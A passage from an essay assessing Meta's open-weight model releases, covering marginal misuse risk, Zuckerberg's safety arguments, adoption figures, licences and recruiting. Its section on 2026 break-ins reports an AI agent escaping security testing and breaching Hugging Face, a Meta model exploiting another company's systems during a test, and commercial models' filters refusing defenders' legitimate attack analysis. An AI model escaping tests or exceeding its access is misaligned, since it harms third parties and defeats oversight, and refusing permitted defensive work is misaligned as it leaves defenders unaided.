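4. Present evidence of the added risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" examined seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured the added risk from open models. This lack of evidence does not show that open models are safe. The paper also covered models of Llama 2's generation, and predicted that the risk would change as models and defences improved.

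Open models have since come much closer to the best closed ones. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that they were less than a year behind. The update also describes how developers layer their safeguards, adding some in training and others when they offer the model to users, and then monitoring its use. With an open-weight model, the developer controls only the safeguards added in training, and whoever runs the model decides about the rest. The 2026 edition found that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a policy institute. The difficulty of tracing misuse also makes the added risk harder to measure, because few known cases may only mean that investigators could not identify the model.

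By the marginal test, Muse Spark Open probably added little risk, because an attacker could already download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. But every developer can compare its model with the previous release in this way, so no single model seems to add much danger, even as the best freely available one becomes steadily more capable.

### From scrutiny to a balance of power

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg repeated that models should be safer if more people can examine them. He also addressed deliberate misuse, arguing that if everyone has models of about the same generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to restrain small criminals.

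By August 2026 his main argument had become balance of power, which he called "the foundation of safety" in the essay. He imagined that one person with a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had such a system, people would use it to find and repair weaknesses everywhere. He still wrote that widely used open source systems had proven more secure because more people can find flaws in them and users can easily upgrade. But he no longer relied on outsiders making Meta's models safer.

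The older argument gave investors a reason to support openness, because Meta would get a better model back. The newer one is about benefits to society. Even if it is correct, Meta's shareholders pay for the model but share its safety benefits with everyone else.

A balance of power doesn't strictly require open weights either. In the same essay, Zuckerberg promised billions of people free access to Meta's AI, which Meta can provide with a closed model. But Meta can't take away an open model once someone has downloaded it, and that guarantee is valuable to anyone who worries about concentrated power.

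The argument depends most on whether defenders can act as quickly as attackers. An attacker needs only one unrepaired system, while a hospital with the same model still has to find the flaw, test a repair and install it. Zuckerberg partly allowed for this by proposing that AI companies give governments unfinished versions of new models, so that governments could strengthen critical systems before release. This sensible step would give selected defenders a head start, but only if companies keep the model from everyone else for a while.

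Biological threats are harder to defend against than hacking, because a software update can't fix human vulnerability to disease. Zuckerberg wrote that this risk called for "additional humility", since there were few precedents, and suggested controlling dangerous materials and speeding up the development of cures. He added that if harmful examples began to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could then stop releasing new models, but it could not recall the copies already in circulation.

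*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quoted two critics of the essay, only one of whom discussed openness. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that shared access to open models helps people protect systems for voting and benefits, but said that if everyone used Meta's designs, only Meta would benefit. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, pointed to recent break-ins by AI models, including one of Meta's, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

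### The break-ins of 2026

Zuckerberg's main example in the essay was Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to break into its systems, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack. The models' safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The model helped staff work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Because it ran in-house, Hugging Face did not have to send the attack data, or the credentials it contained, to another company.

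This is good evidence that open-weight models can help defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that these models let the company work "without asking anyone's permission". He has a reason to favor open models because his business depends on them, but the blocked requests were a real obstacle. A company with closed models could remove that obstacle by loosening restrictions for verified defenders, although they would still have to send it their sensitive data.

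Zuckerberg overstated slightly when he wrote that companies such as Hugging Face had used open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face reported using GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack, but did not credit it with the repairs. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The model was Chinese, so the episode shows the value of having some capable open model available, but reveals much less about what Meta gained by releasing its own.

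Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI revealed that its own models had been involved, as Fortune (2026) reported. Those models were closed, so keeping weights secret did not prevent the best-known AI break-in of the year, which began when an agent escaped from OpenAI's security testing.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its own models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service during a security test. Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for Meta, had accidentally given the model access to the internet. The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's internal systems, according to *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Irregular said the model had not escaped the test environment or carried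 out a sophisticated attack.

Openness did not cause the break-in, since Muse Spark 1.1 was a closed model. The incident also shows that Meta can hire outsiders to look for dangerous abilities without publishing any weights. But it matters for Meta's later releases, because ten weeks afterwards Meta published the weights of the next version, which presumably has similar abilities, and anyone can deliberately connect that model to the internet.

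According to Claims Journal, the Trump administration told developers that its planned voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models such as Llama. That leaves more of the testing to Meta and any outsiders who choose to do it.

### The safety training of Muse Spark Open

Releasing a model's weights changes the safety case, because people who download them can leave out the safeguards around the model. Meta (2026) relied partly on such safeguards when it judged the original Muse Spark safe enough to use in its assistant. Before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta therefore gave it extra safety training, which PyTorch describes as making the model more robust against misuse when it runs without such safeguards. The model card that Lambert quotes still recommends adding safeguards.

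So openness probably did make this model safer in one respect, but through a different process than Zuckerberg described. Meta did the safety work before the release because it would lose control of the model afterwards. It reported strong safeguards in the risk categories it had measured, and promised a full evaluation report. For an open model, the most relevant result is how well those safeguards hold up after further training. On the day of the release, Meta encouraged developers to do such training with free tools.

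Meta could use Muse Spark Open to test Zuckerberg's claim about scrutiny. It could publish the faults that outsiders report, show whether later Muse models still have them, and compare them with what hired testers such as Irregular find in its closed models with the same effort. If volunteers regularly found serious faults that the hired testers had missed, and Meta fixed them, Zuckerberg would have been right. Whether the release also made the world safer would depend on how often attackers used the model for something they could not have done with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

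## Did Meta's models become a standard and help it recruit?

The other two benefits Zuckerberg cited depended on developers choosing to build on Llama rather than on another model, and on researchers valuing openness enough for it to affect where they worked.

### Why PyTorch became a standard

Zuckerberg argued that when Meta's software becomes a standard, Meta can easily add other companies' inventions to its products. Meta's PyTorch toolkit is the clearest example. Researchers liked it because they could run and debug it line by line, like ordinary Python code, and OpenAI made it its standard toolkit in 2020. In 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to an independent foundation with Google, Microsoft and Nvidia on its board. vLLM, the outside program that beat Meta's own inference software, is built on PyTorch, so it already suited the way Meta's engineers worked.

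A language model is easier to abandon than PyTorch. A company leaving PyTorch has to rewrite its code, but one that uses a model through an API can often switch by changing an address and a model name, then retesting its prompts. If it has customised the model, it must repeat the training on the new one, though it can reuse its data. Outside improvements are also harder to carry into a model's next version. PyTorch's maintainers can merge an outsider's code, but Meta could not copy an outsider's customised Llama 3 weights into Llama 4, which had a different internal design.

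A method developed on one model can work on another even when the weights can't be reused. LLaMA gives each token a position number, and Meta had trained the first version on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev showed that dividing the position numbers by four let the model handle about 8,000 tokens after some further training, because the divided numbers stayed within the range it had been trained on. The method suited Meta's models because he had developed it on one of them. But Meta's researchers had found the same method independently and published it that month, so Meta gained little from his work.

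Other companies also copied Llama's design. DeepSeek's first language model largely followed it, as did Yi, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI. Tools written for Llama therefore worked with many competing models after small changes. That made Llama a technical standard of a sort, but also made it easier for developers to switch to those models.

### How Qwen overtook Llama

*How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that by November 2024, people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times from sites such as Hugging Face. Meta reported 1 billion downloads in March 2025 and 1.2 billion that April. Nathan Lambert, then at the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman that more than 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama.

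That estimate was probably too high. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and counted derivatives, the customised versions that developers publish. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024, a month after Meta released Llama 3.1. New derivatives are not the same as use, but 44% is far below 90%. Llama was still the most popular family to build on that summer, and one of the best. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the largest Llama 3.1 model reached a score that a closed model had first reached only 71 days earlier.

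Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts each request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that serves a million customers from one downloaded copy adds one. Small models dominate the totals because automated systems download them repeatedly and because they run on cheap hardware. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of downloads. Their other measures of adoption showed the same trends, so the direction of change is more reliable than any single total.

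Their count is much lower than Meta's because they used a different method. By that count, Alibaba's Qwen family passed Llama at the start of September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to 323.7 million. By March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million, so Qwen had added about four times as many downloads as Llama in those six months.

| Measure | Llama at its peak | Llama later |
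|---|---|---|
| Share of new derivatives on Hugging Face | 44% in August 2024 | 11% in February 2026 |
| Share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter | 37.4% in January 2025 | Zero by August 2025 |

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models, so its figures are closer to actual use. It supplied data only for each month's ten most-used open models, so a zero for Llama means that no Llama model made the list, and people may still have used Llama there. Even so, within a few months of Llama 4's poor reception, Llama had fallen from more than a third of the traffic to too little to appear.

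Developers had started moving from Llama to Alibaba's Qwen models before Llama 4 came out. Lambert and Brand date the turning point to Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba released in many sizes in September 2024. That same month, Meta released its last small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. It then concentrated on much larger models, while Alibaba kept supplying the sizes that developers download most. As of May 2026, sixteen Llama models ranked in the top ten by downloads for their size class, but none was from Llama 4. Llama 3.1 8B, almost two years old, still led its class with 152.4 million downloads.

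Other counts also show that Meta lost ground. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that people downloaded Qwen2.5 models more than 750 million times in 2025 and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 more than 500 million times. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads, found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost share to independent developers and community groups as well as to Chinese companies.

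The gap widened in 2026. Hugging Face reported in August that Meta's models had 227 million downloads so far that year and Google's had 418 million (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Alibaba's figure of 3 billion in six months is not comparable, because it includes other platforms. CCPIT, a Chinese trade body, puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone at about 2 billion, still nine times Meta's total. Qwen's lead is smaller in derivatives: according to the Hugging Face report, as quoted by Constellation Research, 151,448 models are built on Qwen, 2.6 times as many as on all of Meta's models together.

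### Open models without Meta in front

On Meta's July 2024 earnings call, Zuckerberg predicted that people would look back on Llama 3.1 as the point when open source AI began to become the industry standard, "just like Linux is". That prediction combines two possible outcomes, open-weight models becoming common and Meta's becoming the ones that everybody builds on.

Open-weight models have become common, and OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Amazon have all released them. Hugging Face (2026) reported that it had grown to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, although the top 200 models accounted for almost half of all downloads. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on a widely used index of model ability were closed and the next four were open.

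This helps Meta in the way the sceptics described, by pushing down the price of something its products use, whichever open model is most popular. But the benefit Zuckerberg described to investors depends on developers choosing Meta's models. If a start-up builds a better shopping assistant on Qwen, Meta can copy the idea as easily as anyone else, but has no head start in adding it to WhatsApp. Even developers who still use Llama 3.1 are building on a model family that Meta has replaced in its own work.

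Muse Spark Open was partly an attempt to recover that position. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) described Meta's return to open weights as a bet on attracting developers and shaping standards. Lambert considered Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin, and ranked it above GLM-5.2 and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. He thought it was good enough for many companies that want to run their own AI.

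Muse Spark Open led the American open models for about three weeks. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, announced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, called Ergo the best American open model and named Inkling, not Muse Spark Open, as the model it had displaced. Raschka also ranks Ergo first among American open models. He measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, Ergo was 177 days behind, and the leading open model overall, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

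Meta's model could still become widely used without being the best. Lambert wrote that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, even when the Chinese ones come out first. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b supports this claim. Lambert and Brand found that six months after its release, it had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age. The same calculation for Muse Spark Open would be a fairer test of its popularity than comparing its total downloads with those of a much smaller Qwen model.

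Muse Glimmer competes in a more popular size range. Meta compressed it to under 20 gigabytes, small enough to run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that in Meta's own tests, it beat similarly sized Google and Alibaba models on half of about two dozen benchmarks. These results make it a credible choice but give developers who already use Alibaba's Qwen little reason to switch.

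### Whether Llama was open source

PyTorch was appealing as a standard partly because its licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software, so users did not need Meta's continued goodwill. Llama's licence set more conditions, which was one reason people objected when Zuckerberg called the models open source.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the accepted definition of open source software. A licence must allow people to redistribute and modify the code, and must not discriminate against any person, group or field of work. In October 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI, which also requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama fails both definitions because of its licence, and also fails the AI definition because Meta has not disclosed its training data.

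That month the OSI accused Meta of "confusing" users and "polluting" the term "open source", and pointed out that Google and Microsoft had switched to "open weights". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the argument reminded him of people who insist that only vinyl is good music. He also said that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet the OSI's definition, and that nobody owned the term. He had a point about the data requirement, since two years later Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases met it. But that doesn't answer the objection to the licence, because Meta could have published the same weights on ordinary open source terms, as it later did with Muse Glimmer.

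| Condition | Llama 4 | Muse Spark Open | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Products show "Built with Llama", and derived models include "Llama" in their names | Products show "Built with Muse" | Redistributors keep the licence and notices |
| Size limit | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Companies above $20 million a month in revenue need a separate licence | None |
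| Use policy | Yes | Yes | None |
| Outputs | Models trained on them must carry the Llama name | The other conditions apply to outputs too | No conditions |

Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users was aimed at Meta's largest competitors and affected almost no one else. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, explains that under Llama 4's licence the limit applies only to user numbers in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that passed 700 million later would not need new permission. Llama 4's use policy had a much broader exclusion, which withheld the licence for multimodal models, those that handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. They could still use other firms' products built on those models. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released were multimodal, so a company based in the EU could not build directly on either.

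The revenue limit for Muse Spark Open is far lower, and its scope is less certain. Lambert first described it as covering companies with more than $20 million a month in revenue across their whole business. Five days later, the lecture slides *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) listed it as a limit for inference services, meaning firms that sell access to the model. The narrower version would mainly protect Meta's API from hosting companies, while the broader one would also apply to a mid-sized retailer that put the model in its app. The licence permits internal research and applications.

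The terms on outputs may discourage developers more than the revenue limit. Many companies make small models by distillation, and Lambert thought it legally unclear whether they could safely use Muse Spark Open for this. Zuckerberg had argued two months earlier that anyone should be free to learn from what they can observe, which is hard to reconcile with conditions on a model's outputs.

Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has none of these problems. It also makes Glimmer much more likely than Muse Spark Open to qualify for the AI Act's open source exemption, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences with user thresholds or separate commercial terms.

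Restrictive terms did not stop Llama from leading in 2024, and Lambert wrote that licences had not yet determined which models people adopted. Almost nobody complied with the attribution rules. Meta's competitors have added conditions too. Kimi K3 has a similar revenue limit, and Ergo has a revenue-sharing licence. But Llama had few strong open competitors in early 2024, whereas in 2026 a developer who dislikes Meta's terms can choose a permissively licensed model from Alibaba, DeepSeek or OpenAI. Lambert called complex licences an unnecessary risk for companies trying to win developers back.

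### Whether openness brought researchers to Meta

The best direct evidence for the recruiting claim predates Llama by ten years. In 2013 Zuckerberg asked Yann LeCun, already one of the most respected researchers in the field, to run Facebook's new AI laboratory. LeCun told Goldman that his first question was whether the company would open-source its work, and that he was thrilled to hear it already did so with its platform software. His presence then helped attract others. But he was asking about research and software generally, at a time when Facebook gave up very little by sharing them.

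Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, made a similar claim in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that the company lost nothing by publishing and open-sourcing its work, that engineers feel a sense of achievement when others follow their work, and that this gives a company cultural appeal. DeepSeek recruited a strong team largely from Chinese universities, so he may well have been right, but like Zuckerberg, he was an employer describing what employees want.

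Better evidence comes from outside AI. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who had received several job offers. He compared the offers each person received, because the best scientists might get both higher pay and more freedom to publish, which would hide any trade-off in a comparison between people. Companies that let their scientists publish offered about a quarter less. This suggests that some researchers will give up substantial pay for openness, although publishing a paper is different from releasing a model's weights, and the sums were tiny by the standards of AI pay in 2025.

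Openness did not stop most of the first Llama's researchers from leaving Meta. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that 11 of the original paper's 14 authors had left, and that five had joined Mistral, a French company that two of them had co-founded. Mistral also releases open-weight models, so these researchers may have valued openness but not needed Meta for it. Publishing the work had made them famous, which made it easier to raise money or find another job. Meta seems to have retained less of its AI staff than three competitors that kept their best models closed. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Meta retained 64% over two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

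Those figures mostly cover the years when Meta was releasing its best models, so they are evidence against a large effect on retention. A smaller effect is still possible, since Meta might have lost even more people if Llama had been closed.

Meta's 2025 hiring drive is harder still to reconcile with Zuckerberg's claim. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in a deal that also brought Alexandr Wang to Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few senior people had received such offers. Bloomberg reported a package of more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models. On 30 June Zuckerberg sent staff a list of eleven new hires, seven of them from OpenAI and most of the others from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

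These people had chosen to work at closed labs before Meta approached them, so openness was probably not their main concern. Meta also could not promise it, because leaders of the new division were discussing a closed model that summer. Zuckerberg told The Information in July that candidates wanted as few people reporting to them and as many chips as possible, whereas in February 2024 he had told investors that researchers wanted to work on open systems.

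Openness may have helped less directly, by reducing the training new hires needed. Zuckerberg had also argued in July 2023 that newcomers would already know Meta's tools, and anyone hired from OpenAI had probably used PyTorch for years. The same familiarity made it easier for Meta's engineers to move to OpenAI.

Two of the main supporters of openness inside Meta left as well. Joelle Pineau, who had pushed with LeCun for a wide release of Llama 2, announced her departure in April 2025, while Meta was still releasing its models. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company working on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had argued for years that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, and that view explains his departure at least as well as Meta's retreat from openness does.

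By October 2026 the new division had built Muse Wonder, a closed model close to the frontier, so Meta could evidently recruit a strong team without promising to release its best work. It may have had to pay more as a result, but nobody outside the company can tell how much more, because pay, computing power and Meta's reputation changed in the same period as its policy on releasing weights. Llama 4 damaged that reputation, the new division had far more chips than the old one, and candidates who accepted nine-figure offers presumably had several reasons to do so.

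Meta could separate these effects using its records of who received an offer, how much it was worth, what competing offers the candidate mentioned and whether they accepted. It could compare candidates with similar offers before and after April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Engineers hired to work on PyTorch could serve as a comparison group, since PyTorch stayed open throughout. If acceptance rates fell for model researchers but not for PyTorch engineers, at the same pay and with the same access to chips, the change in openness would be the most likely cause.
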